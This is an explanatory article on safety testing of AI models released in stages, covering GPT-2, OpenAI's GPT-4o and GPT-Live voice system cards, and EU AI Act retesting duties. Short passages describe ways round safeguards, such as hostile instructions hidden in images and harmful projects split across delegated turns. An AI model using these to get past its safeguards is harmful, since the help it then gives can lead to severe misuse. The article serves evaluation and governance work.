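# Safety testing when an AI model's capabilities are released in stages

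## What it means to release a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer first offers only some of an AI model's abilities, or offers the model to only some users, and adds the rest in later stages. A company might start with a chatbot that reads and writes text, add speech some months later, and then let it browse the web, trying out each addition on a few thousand customers before everyone else gets it. Safety testing has to continue through these stages, because what users have after each one differs from what the developer tested before it.

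The model at the centre of such a product is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights. These are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the output is useful. A model's modalities are the kinds of data it takes in or gives out, such as text, images, audio and video. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that a developer builds around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content processing and web access. Tools such as a browser or a place to run code give the model affordances, which are things it can do because its surroundings allow them. Developers also write scaffolding, software that helps a model plan, remember and use its tools over many steps.

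Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. Some are trained into the model's weights, such as refusals of requests for help with a weapon. Others are separate from the weights, such as filters on questions and answers, monitoring of use, and checks on who opens an account. A configuration consists of the weights and the inputs, outputs, tools, computing budget and safeguards that users get at one stage.

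Much of this testing consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or cause it on its own. Testers may ask the model expert questions, have it attack practice computer networks, or run an uplift study, which compares how people perform a task with the model's help and without it, for example with only the internet. The results depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. Poor elicitation produces a low score, which testers can mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

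Testers can run an evaluation with the model's safeguards off or on. With the safeguards off, ideally on a version of the model that does not refuse, the score reflects what the model can do, and so what someone could get from it by breaking through the safeguards or stealing the weights. With the safeguards on, testers act as attackers and measure how much dangerous help they can still get. A low score with the safeguards on is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because refusing can look much like not knowing the answer. Bengio and colleagues report that companies' safety frameworks, which are their plans for handling severe risks, commonly require both a capability evaluation before safeguards and an analysis of the risk that remains after them. Developers then publish results in a system card, which describes the tests and safeguards as they stood at a particular release.

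### Ways of dividing a release

A developer can stage a release by size, training a family of models and releasing the weakest first. These are separate models with a common design, since each has its own weights. Staging by modality usually keeps the same weights but lets users give the model, or get from it, another kind of data. OpenAI did this in 2024 when it offered GPT-4o's text and image abilities before the new voice mode. A developer can also stage by tools, switching on browsing, code execution or access to outside data. Adding a modality or a tool can be a large step. In *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI lists adding video to a text-only model and connecting a model to live databases as examples of updates that call for renewed governance.

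A developer can stage a release by changing who can use the model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes starting with a small, selected group on a hosted service, where the developer can update or withdraw every copy if something goes wrong. A flaw that appears at that point harms fewer people. The developer can also increase how much access users have. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a technical developer proposes publishing the research and architecture first, then opening an API (a connection through which other software uses a model on the developer's servers), and only later releasing the weights.

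The last step, publishing the weights, is the only one that can't be undone. Once the weights are public, people fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards, compress it, merge it with other models or build it into agents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that an evaluation of the original does not transfer to these derivatives. Developers also don't always choose when the weights become public. In 2022, Stability AI began by hosting its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days in, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

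A weight update differs from all of these changes because it can affect any of the model's behavior. The developer trains the model further and replaces the old weights, though the interface may look the same. When a stage adds a browser to fixed weights, testers know what is new, and the old results still describe the model without a browser. After further training, the model may answer the same typed question differently or change what it refuses, so testers need to recheck even the parts of the product that look untouched. Developers often release an update and a new feature on the same day, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a change in the results.

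### GPT-2

Discussion of staged release in AI goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonations and spam at scale, so it took the unusual step of withholding the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published a much smaller one. OpenAI released the larger versions over the next nine months.

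| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI did at that step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published a technical paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four sizes; shared the two larger models with partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a first report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the final report and a detector for GPT-2's text |

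(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI explained in May that the gaps would give people time to assess the models' properties, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the effects of each stage. In the final report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) add that findings from smaller models were meant to inform what OpenAI did with larger ones. In the meantime, four outside institutions studied misuse, detection, bias and readers' reactions.

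OpenAI learned a fair amount from releasing GPT-2 in stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. The last gain was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist material and got usable propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better.

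OpenAI found discussion of misuse on public forums but no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out. I would not rely heavily on this finding, and neither did Solaiman and colleagues, who note that state-backed groups are much harder to observe than forum users.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still completed its staged release, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". The episode is therefore better evidence that a company can stage a release than that waiting prevented any harm.

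*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) relays the criticism that staged release prevents independent researchers from properly evaluating a model while its developer withholds the full version. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a partial remedy, in which audits take place during the staged release and a neutral board chooses who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing access over an unflattering result.

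### One result, one configuration

GPT-2 is also a small example of the central problem with testing in stages, because test results changed with the model's size, settings and further training. OpenAI hoped to learn about large models from small ones, but its simplest detector was 88% accurate at telling the smallest model's text from human text and only 74% accurate with the largest model's. Guessing would score 50%. When OpenAI restricted the models to choosing each word from the 40 most likely, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. A second method scored between 83% and 85% on the largest model's text, but 76% after the testers fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews.

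Some results still held at the next model size. Solaiman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the two largest models, though the largest was more receptive to a non-English language written in a non-Latin script. OpenAI knew which findings still held only because it repeated the tests.

A test result describes one configuration of a system, and each stage of a release creates a new one. The new configuration can differ in ability, as when a model that could only describe an attack on a computer network is given the means to run code. It can also differ in how well its safeguards work. For example, a filter that catches a dangerous request in typed text may miss the same request in a photograph of handwriting. Sometimes only the users change, and a weakness that a thousand vetted customers didn't find may be found when a million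 unvetted users get access.

Developers can't simply test everything in advance, because each feature that can be on or off doubles the number of configurations. Four such features (image input, voice, browsing and code execution) make 16, not counting different computing budgets or groups of users. A release that adds the four one at a time goes through only five, which is an advantage of staging. But developers can't infer the results for the fifth configuration from the first four, because features interact. For example, a model needs both browsing and image input to open a web page and read hostile instructions hidden in a picture there.

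Matching the configuration is only the minimum. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world.

### Caution or an unfinished feature

Companies also stage releases for practical reasons. A voice feature may lag or mishear accents, the company may lack the chips to serve everyone, or its lawyers may still be working through one country's rules. From outside, these releases look the same as those staged out of caution, because in both cases the company announces a feature and gives it to only a few people at first. A company can also have both kinds of reasons at once.

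Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how developers safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models. Companies' published accounts can be very brief. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework whose list of safety measures includes "Staged release to prepare the external ecosystem", which leaves open what the developer would look for between stages.

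Even a long public explanation may not end disagreement over withholding a model. After OpenAI explained why it was withholding GPT-2, some researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt while others thought it a smart precaution, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right but criticised how OpenAI had done it.

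One reasonable sign that a release is staged for safety is that some finding could stop the next stage. OpenAI met that standard in August 2019, when it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to publish the largest version. The motive for staging matters less to whoever decides what to test. A voice feature that arrives late because engineers hadn't finished it changes the configuration just as much as one the company held back on purpose. The unfinished feature may even be harder to test, since testers may have had no working version at the first stage.

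### When each step is small

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI governance and runs the site AI Lab Watch, doubted in *Staged release* (2024) that the practice matters much. He noted that the term had grown vague since GPT-2. For models that stay on a company's servers, it could mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with few users, or leaving out functions such as fine-tuning and plugins. He argued that few releases advance the frontier substantially, and that small advances hardly need to be staged. He also thought staging would be superfluous for a company that did everything else well, from eliciting dangerous capabilities before release to monitoring for misuse afterward.

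He added the caveat that no company yet seemed to him to do everything else very well. The argument also held only while models showed no warning signs of dangerous capabilities, and staging would matter more once smallish advances could enable catastrophic misuse. He tentatively suggested that companies first release frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, or limit fuller access to trusted users or a group small enough to monitor closely.

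The second limit has since become relevant. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had reached a dangerous threshold. These developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. By 2026, Anthropic's limited first release of its Mythos model had prompted a forum post, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, which argued for making such limited releases standard. By Stein-Perlman's own reasoning, the case for staging is stronger now than when he wrote.

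Staging can also be meant to keep each advance small. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, in remarks that Simon Willison reposted, saw a safety opportunity in deploying successive snapshots from a single training run, so that each model is only slightly better than the last and prediction errors are found early. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post argued that a small advance is reassuring only if the new model also has no unpatched weaknesses that somewhat broader testing would find. A model no more capable than its predecessor can still have untested safeguards, for example if it comes with a voice channel whose filters nobody has yet tried to break.

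## Two voice releases compared: GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-Live in 2026

OpenAI has published system cards for two generations of ChatGPT's voice mode, GPT-4o in August 2024 and GPT-Live in July 2026. GPT-Live replaced a voice mode that, according to Willison's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), was based on a model from the GPT-4o era. Both times, OpenAI already had many results from testing in text and had to decide how far they would hold for speech.

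### GPT-4o: text in May, voice in the summer

ChatGPT's original voice feature chained three models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. The language model received only text, so text tests covered most of what it could do wrong. GPT-4o takes in text, sound, images and video through a single neural network and can answer directly in speech. An accent, an angry tone or traffic noise can therefore affect its answer.

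OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, as 吕 reports in *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At first, the model gave users only text output. The new voice mode was in a limited alpha, a trial with few users, when OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August.

Before that, more than 100 outside red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem) had worked on the model from early March to late June. They spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries. The work had four phases:

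- Ten people tried early versions that handled only sound and text, one question and answer at a time.
- Thirty people tested versions with the first safeguards, which also accepted images, and held some longer conversations.
- Sixty-five people tested improved safeguards on versions that could produce images too.
- Sixty-five people used near-final versions through the iPhone app, speaking in real time and showing the model video.

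The last phase was the only one in which testers used roughly what ChatGPT's users would get. Developers were due to get access through the API instead, and red teaming of that access was still going on when the system card came out. Because OpenAI released the model in stages rather than all at once in May, testers could keep working on voice for weeks after text users had the model.

### Turning written tests into spoken ones

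Red teamers find new kinds of failure, but they don't give a developer a score to compare over time. To get such scores for GPT-4o, OpenAI used Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system, to convert the prompts in its large collection of written safety tests to speech. GPT-4o answered the spoken prompts, and a classifier graded a transcript of each answer by the same rules it used for text.

OpenAI stated three limits of this method. Voice Engine may garble a prompt, especially one with equations, code or unusual layout, so a bad result could come from Voice Engine rather than GPT-4o. OpenAI skipped or reworked such prompts. The recordings may also differ from real use, where people vary their tone, talk over each other and call from noisy places. Finally, a transcript of the answer leaves out anything GPT-4o did with sound alone, such as adding sound effects or changing voice.

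The second limit looks the most serious because testers noticed that safeguards seemed to weaken when the audio was poor, when there was background noise or echo, or when someone interrupted the model. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal and gave no failure rate, but the scored tests used clean recordings, which left out the conditions under which testers had seen problems.

On those clean recordings, GPT-4o scored 0.95 for avoiding unsafe answers in text and 0.93 in speech. It scored 0.81 in text and 0.82 in speech for not refusing harmless requests. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained into the model for text carried over well to speech.

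The card's appendix gives different figures for what appears to be the same comparison, 0.99 for text and 1.0 for speech, and OpenAI put these higher figures in the main table of the card's web version. It didn't explain the difference. Speech scores as slightly safer than text in the higher pair and slightly less safe in the other. The gap is small in both, so the conclusion about refusals still holds, but anyone who wants a baseline for a later voice release would have to ask OpenAI which pair to use.

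The appendix also lists separate text scores for the GPT-4o then in production and the version behind the new voice mode, so OpenAI did more than turn on speech in the model people were already using. The two versions had similar text scores. Both scored 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers, and for not refusing harmless requests the new version scored 0.89 and the old one 0.91.

### Risks that come with sound

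Some risks had no written test that could be converted to audio. A model that accepts audio might identify a stranger from a recording of their voice, so OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse. An early version refused in 83% of the cases where it should have, and the deployed version in 98%. The model was still supposed to name the source of a famous quotation, whoever read it aloud, and its accuracy on these requests rose from 70% to 83%. OpenAI also wanted it to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence but to give a hedged answer about an accent. The early version handled 60% of such requests correctly, and the deployed version 84%.

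Testers also found that on rare occasions GPT-4o began speaking in a voice like the user's own, a failure that can't occur in text. OpenAI linked some instances to short, often inaudible messages, for example from someone coughing or driving a noisy car. It added a classifier that checks the output as the model produces it and ends the conversation if the voice differs from the approved one. In OpenAI's internal tests the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about one in 25 of its alarms in English was false.

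OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o treated accents unequally by comparing its responses to three of OpenAI's own voices with its responses to 27 voices of English speakers from many countries. OpenAI found no significant difference in how well the model answered questions or in its refusals. It left accents in other languages for later tests.

OpenAI also reused older text filters as safeguards. It ran its moderation classifier over conversation transcripts to catch erotic or violent requests, and noted that it hadn't designed these measures for nonverbal sounds such as screams or gunshots. During the alpha, it also told the model not to sing at all, as one of its copyright precautions. A blanket ban is a reasonable way to put off testing at an early stage, but the developer needs to do the tests when it lifts the ban.

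### Severe risks, mostly in text

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, at the time covered cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Of these, OpenAI tested only persuasion in speech.

| Risk from GPT-4o | Tested in text? | Tested in speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Yes | Yes, with written prompts read aloud |
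| Identifying a speaker | Does not apply | Yes |
| Guessing a speaker's traits | Does not apply | Yes |
| Speaking in an unapproved voice | Does not apply | Yes |
| Unequal treatment of accents | Does not apply | Yes, in English |
| Noise, echoes and interruptions | Does not apply | Anecdotes only |
| Emotional reliance on the model | Observations only | Observations only |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes, with a different measure |
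| Cyberattacks | Yes | No |
| Biological threats | Yes | No |
| Acting autonomously | Yes | No |

The text tests were fairly thorough for their time. Given suitable software and ten attempts at each of 172 hacking-competition tasks, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school-level tasks and 1% of the professional-level ones. OpenAI also had experts and novices answer questions about making a biological weapon, using the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that didn't refuse. In 100 text-only trials, GPT-4o never completed a full task testing whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. Two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, also studied GPT-4o after the text launch.

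OpenAI concluded that voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". This is easy to accept for hacking, because dictating code is awkward, an attacker can type instead, and the text scores were so low that speech would have had to add a lot. The argument is a little weaker for biology, since a novice wearing gloves at a lab bench might get more from a spoken guide than from a screen. OpenAI was careful about a similar inference elsewhere in the card. After testing GPT-4o's medical knowledge in text, it wrote that more work was needed to learn whether those results would carry over to voice, as it had seen refusals do.

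The persuasion study tested speech directly by measuring how far people's hypothetical party preferences moved after they listened to GPT-4o or a human. The more than 3,800 participants either heard a recorded clip or had a spoken conversation. All were in US states where one party was expected to win the Senate race comfortably.

GPT-4o's clips had an effect of 6.08%, compared with 7.82% for the human clips, and its conversations had an effect of 5.74%, compared with 8.85% for conversations with a person. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen to 0.82%, and that of the AI clips was slightly negative.

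OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and just into medium for text. These ratings don't show that GPT-4o was less persuasive aloud than in writing, because the two studies measured different outcomes and compared the model with different people. The text study measured opinions on particular political topics and compared GPT-4o with professional writers, whom it beat in three cases out of twelve.

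### GPT-Live: a voice with another model behind it

OpenAI launched GPT-Live on 8 July 2026, when more than 150 million people a week were using voice or dictation in ChatGPT. The new models are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time, so they can murmur agreement or stop when someone interrupts. GPT-Live-1 went to paying users and a smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, to everyone else.

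The bigger change for testing is that GPT-Live delegates some of its work. It handles the conversation, but when a question needs a web search or long reasoning, it passes the work to a second model and speaks the result. At launch the second model was GPT-5.5, in a fast version or, for paying users who chose it, a version that reasons for longer. Voice users had previously been getting answers from a GPT-4o-era model. OpenAI reported that GPT-Live scored substantially higher than the old voice mode on GPQA, a test of expert-level biology, chemistry and physics, so users could now get more scientific knowledge by speaking.

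OpenAI held some features back from GPT-Live, which started without video or screen sharing and, according to Thurrott (2026), without connected apps and plugins. Users who wanted to show ChatGPT something on video had to go back to the older voice mode.

OpenAI left delegation on for the safety tests in its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), so that the results would apply to the system users had. It also built safeguards that check a conversation as it unfolds and can steer or interrupt an answer, play a spoken warning, or end the call.

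### Real and synthetic speech

OpenAI wrote two new sets of tests for GPT-Live. The first used recordings of voice chats that people had agreed to share. OpenAI removed personal details and chose difficult cases in which the older Advanced Voice Mode had not yet given ideal answers. For the second set, OpenAI generated prompts from its own safety policies to test rare cases and the limits of what it allows, then converted them into speech. It had used much the same conversion for GPT-4o, but it generated the GPT-Live prompts specifically for these tests.

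The scores below compare the old voice mode with GPT-Live-1, and higher is better. The card doesn't define the score, but OpenAI had used a similar one in an addendum to its GPT-5 card to measure whether an answer contains anything its policies forbid.

| Category | Real speech, old → new | Synthetic speech, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
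| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Hate | No test | 0.87 → 1.00 |
| Gore | No test | 0.61 → 0.97 |

The gain on illicit behaviour was large in both sets. But GPT-Live-1 did worse than the old mode on emotional reliance in the real conversations, and the mini model fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on sexual content. OpenAI reported both declines and said neither was statistically significant.

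Some results may still have got worse. If the two models' errors were independent, a fall from 0.88 to 0.82 would need about 270 prompts to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts, so readers can't tell whether the test was large enough to detect a real decline of that size.

OpenAI picked the real conversations by looking for cases where the old model had done less than well. Some of those lapses would have been due to chance, so a new model that was no better on average would tend to score higher on those prompts. This probably inflates GPT-Live's scores somewhat, which makes its lower score on emotional reliance more worrying.

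On emotional reliance, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on the synthetic prompts but fell on the real conversations. OpenAI sensibly explains such differences by noting that its synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed dangers, while real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. Someone who is coming to depend on a chatbot may never say anything that would stand out in a single prompt, so the real conversations seem the better guide to this risk.

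Neither set measures how often GPT-Live fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately made both hard. OpenAI had made the same distinction in its GPT-5.1 card, between test sets close to a worst case and live measurements of how common a problem is.

It is also unclear whether GPT-Live received audio or transcripts in the real-speech tests. According to the card, OpenAI transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and then evaluates it. If the model received the transcript, these tests left out the tone, hesitation and noise that make real speech worth collecting, and only the synthetic set tested how the model handles audio. However, OpenAI's launch post describes the new tests as "audio-native", which suggests that the model received the audio itself.

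Red teaming may have filled part of this gap. Testers worked on GPT-Live with the surrounding safeguards switched off, first before it had any safety training and then in two later rounds. Their tests included distorted audio, childlike voices, impersonation and scams. OpenAI wrote that the later rounds showed its fixes were robust, but it did not report scores or the number of testers.

### Three arguments in place of tests

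For severe risks, OpenAI relied mainly on argument. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews launches, decided that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly count as "High" in any category of the Preparedness Framework when working without delegation. High is the level at which the framework calls for special safeguards. But users get GPT-Live with delegation, so the card gives three further reasons to cover that configuration.

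OpenAI didn't run its tests for AI self-improvement, which measure how well a model can do AI research, because both GPT-Live models had scored below its flagship, GPT-5.5 Thinking, on "several intelligence evaluations". This is a reasonable shortcut, since a model that is worse at reasoning in general is unlikely to be better at AI research. But it depends on GPT-5.5 Thinking itself being below the self-improvement threshold, and on the evaluations being relevant to research ability. The system card doesn't name the evaluations or give the scores. The shortcut would also fail for any skill that the voice models have and GPT-5.5 Thinking lacks, such as keeping a stranger talking on the phone.

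**The safeguards on OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.5, also apply to work that GPT-Live delegates to it.** If a user asks GPT-Live for help with a pathogen and it passes the question to GPT-5.5, that model should refuse just as it would in a typed chat. OpenAI described GPT-5.5's safeguards as its strongest to date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the preceding model as the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability.

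The weak point is the handover from GPT-Live to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 can refuse only what it recognises as dangerous, which depends on how much of the conversation reaches it. A user might spread a harmful project over a long chat so that each delegated question looks innocent, or GPT-Live might leave out the remark that revealed the purpose. These are possibilities, and OpenAI's monitors, which also cover the spoken conversation, may catch such cases.

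The closest measurement is the 0.97 for illicit behaviour, which OpenAI obtained with delegation on. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't state in the card whether any of the prompts concerned biological weapons. A direct test would be simple to design. Testers could send GPT-5.5 the same dangerous requests by keyboard and through GPT-Live, spread some of them over many turns, and compare the refusals.

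**GPT-Live cannot run code.** It also lacks broad access to tools, apart from those of the models to which it delegates. OpenAI therefore considered the cyber risk from GPT-Live itself highly constrained at launch. This is the firmest of the three arguments because it rests on a fact about the product that an engineer can check. The argument will no longer apply once OpenAI enables additional tools, and OpenAI promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before doing so.

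### Other models behind the same voice

Within months, OpenAI had to rely more on the argument about inherited safeguards. It had announced in July that it would keep replacing the model behind GPT-Live as newer ones came out, but the July scores cover GPT-Live only with GPT-5.5 behind it.

On 10 September, OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API*, 2026). Developers could pair the voice with GPT-6 Astra, a newer flagship, or with a third party's model, and choose its tools. OpenAI's sample code connected GPT-Live to Codex, its coding agent, though with read-only permissions.

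When the voice model delegates work to another company's model, that model's safeguards apply to the work, whatever they are. OpenAI's July argument doesn't cover this case. The added danger may be modest, because OpenAI's protections on the voice model may still help and a developer could always have used the other model without a voice. But that is a new argument, which someone would have to make and check.

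It is also unclear whether the September release triggered the promise to reassess. GPT-Live still wasn't running code itself, so on a narrow reading OpenAI hadn't enabled any additional tools. From a user's point of view, though, GPT-Live had gained a tool, because it could now set a coding agent to work. OpenAI's announcement included benchmark results for turn-taking and customer-service tasks but no safety results, and it didn't mention a reassessment.

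According to the Chinese technology news report *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October and to developers on 20 November, Beijing time, and developers can again choose the model behind it. The updated model has its own system card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

### What improved and what dropped out

OpenAI's tests of everyday harms improved between the two system cards. In 2024, it used tests written for typed input and had a machine read them aloud. By 2026, it could draw on two years of people talking to ChatGPT. The improvement is clearest for emotional reliance. Testers of GPT-4o had noticed users saying things like "This is our last day together", and OpenAI could only promise further study. For GPT-Live, it had a score for emotional reliance, which indicated a possible problem. Testers also tried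 distorted audio on purpose for GPT-Live, whereas for GPT-4o they had only happened to notice it.

For GPT-Live, OpenAI no longer reported figures on recognising speakers, treating different accents equally, or how often the model refuses harmless requests, although red teamers did look at speaker identification. Without the figure for harmless requests, the safety scores are harder to interpret, because a model can score higher by refusing more of everything. GPT-Live's large gains may well be real, but readers can't rule out from the card that some of them came from excess caution.

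In both years OpenAI relied on inference where it hadn't tested directly, and the inference was a larger step in 2026. For GPT-4o, it applied results from text to speech within the same network, and it had at least measured that refusals carried over. For GPT-Live, it applied results from one model to another, without separately testing the handover between them for severe risks. GPT-4o's low scores in hacking and autonomy had also left room for error. The model doing the delegated work in 2026 was far more capable, so a failure in its safeguards would matter more.

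Testing for persuasion declined the most between the two releases. Persuasion was the only severe risk that OpenAI had measured in speech for GPT-4o, but by 2026 the Preparedness Framework no longer tracked it. Red teamers looked at scams and manipulation, but the GPT-Live card reports no study like the 2024 one of 3,800 people. The 2024 result came from a voice that had to wait for its turn to speak. GPT-Live may be more persuasive, since people strongly preferred talking to it in OpenAI's own comparisons.

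## What the law requires before a changed model is released

OpenAI largely decided for itself which tests to repeat when it gave ChatGPT new voices in 2024 and 2026. Several laws now limit that freedom, though none requires a developer to retest a model whenever it adds an input, an output or a tool. The most detailed rules on retesting are in an EU code of practice that companies can choose not to sign. The binding laws set broader duties, and the developer usually judges first whether a change is large enough to trigger them.

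### The AI Act's binding duties

The EU's AI Act gives model developers the heaviest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those advanced enough to cause harm across the EU. It presumes a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text.

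Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, as the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, such as red teaming. But Article 55 doesn't mention new modalities or tools, and it sets no deadline for a second round of tests. The Act's preamble calls for evaluation, particularly before a model first goes on the market, and for attention to the model's risks throughout its life. A company that adds a browser to an existing model therefore still has to assess the risk, but the Act alone doesn't settle which tests it must run or whether it must finish them before users get the browser.

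The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after starting its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer's duties therefore continue through an update, and the duty to test before first release doesn't start again, as it might if the updated model counted as a new one.

Adding voice does trigger some smaller duties. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation up to date and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The documentation must list the model's kinds of input and output, so a developer that adds voice to a text model has to revise it, but doesn't have to publish the revision.

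AI-generated audio has also had to carry a machine-readable mark since 2 August 2026, and chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) for Yicai. GPT-Live launched in July, so it qualified for the extra time. The marks help people recognise synthetic speech, but a developer can comply fully with these rules without testing whether the speech is harmful.

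Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, as GPT-4o was, have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, do require a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

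### Who has signed the code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the Act's duties. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. A company can decline to sign the code, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI, the developer of Grok, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Many signatories have no model near the frontier, so in practice the safety chapter matters for far fewer than 21 companies.

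The code isn't law, even for companies that sign it. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, and it has indicated that it will judge signatories mainly by whether they keep to the code. If a signatory skips a test the code calls for, the Commission therefore has good reason to suspect a breach of Article 55. The Commission would have to argue from the Act's general wording in a case against a company that hasn't signed.

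### Light tests and full assessments

The safety chapter sets out two levels of work. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each company chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework. The code suggests basing them on, for example, elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power per answer, or affordances. A company releasing a model in stages could make each stage a trigger point, and the references to user access and affordances support this approach. The list doesn't include modality, but it is only illustrative.

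In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must complete this assessment before it first puts the model on the market, and again when certain later changes occur. It may also have to repeat the assessment if a light test, an incident or monitoring after release turns up something worrying. The company can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply.

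Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk", together with open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A company therefore doesn't have to test every modality a model has. It could argue that speech adds little to the danger of cyberattacks, as OpenAI concluded for GPT-4o. It would be much harder to argue that images add little danger if a model can read photographs of laboratory equipment.

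The code's wording on manipulation applies most strongly to voice models. Every signatory must assess four risks, which are harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A persuasive voice on the telephone seems clearly relevant to manipulation. OpenAI has signed the code but published no persuasion study for GPT-Live.

That doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI may have assessed manipulation in its confidential report to the AI Office, and GPT-Live may not count as a model with systemic risk in its own right. Even if it doesn't, OpenAI would have to consider what the voice adds to GPT-5.5, the model behind it at launch. The code covers models rather than finished products, but signatories agree that an assessment should account for the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably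 foresee these.

### When a new feature calls for a new assessment

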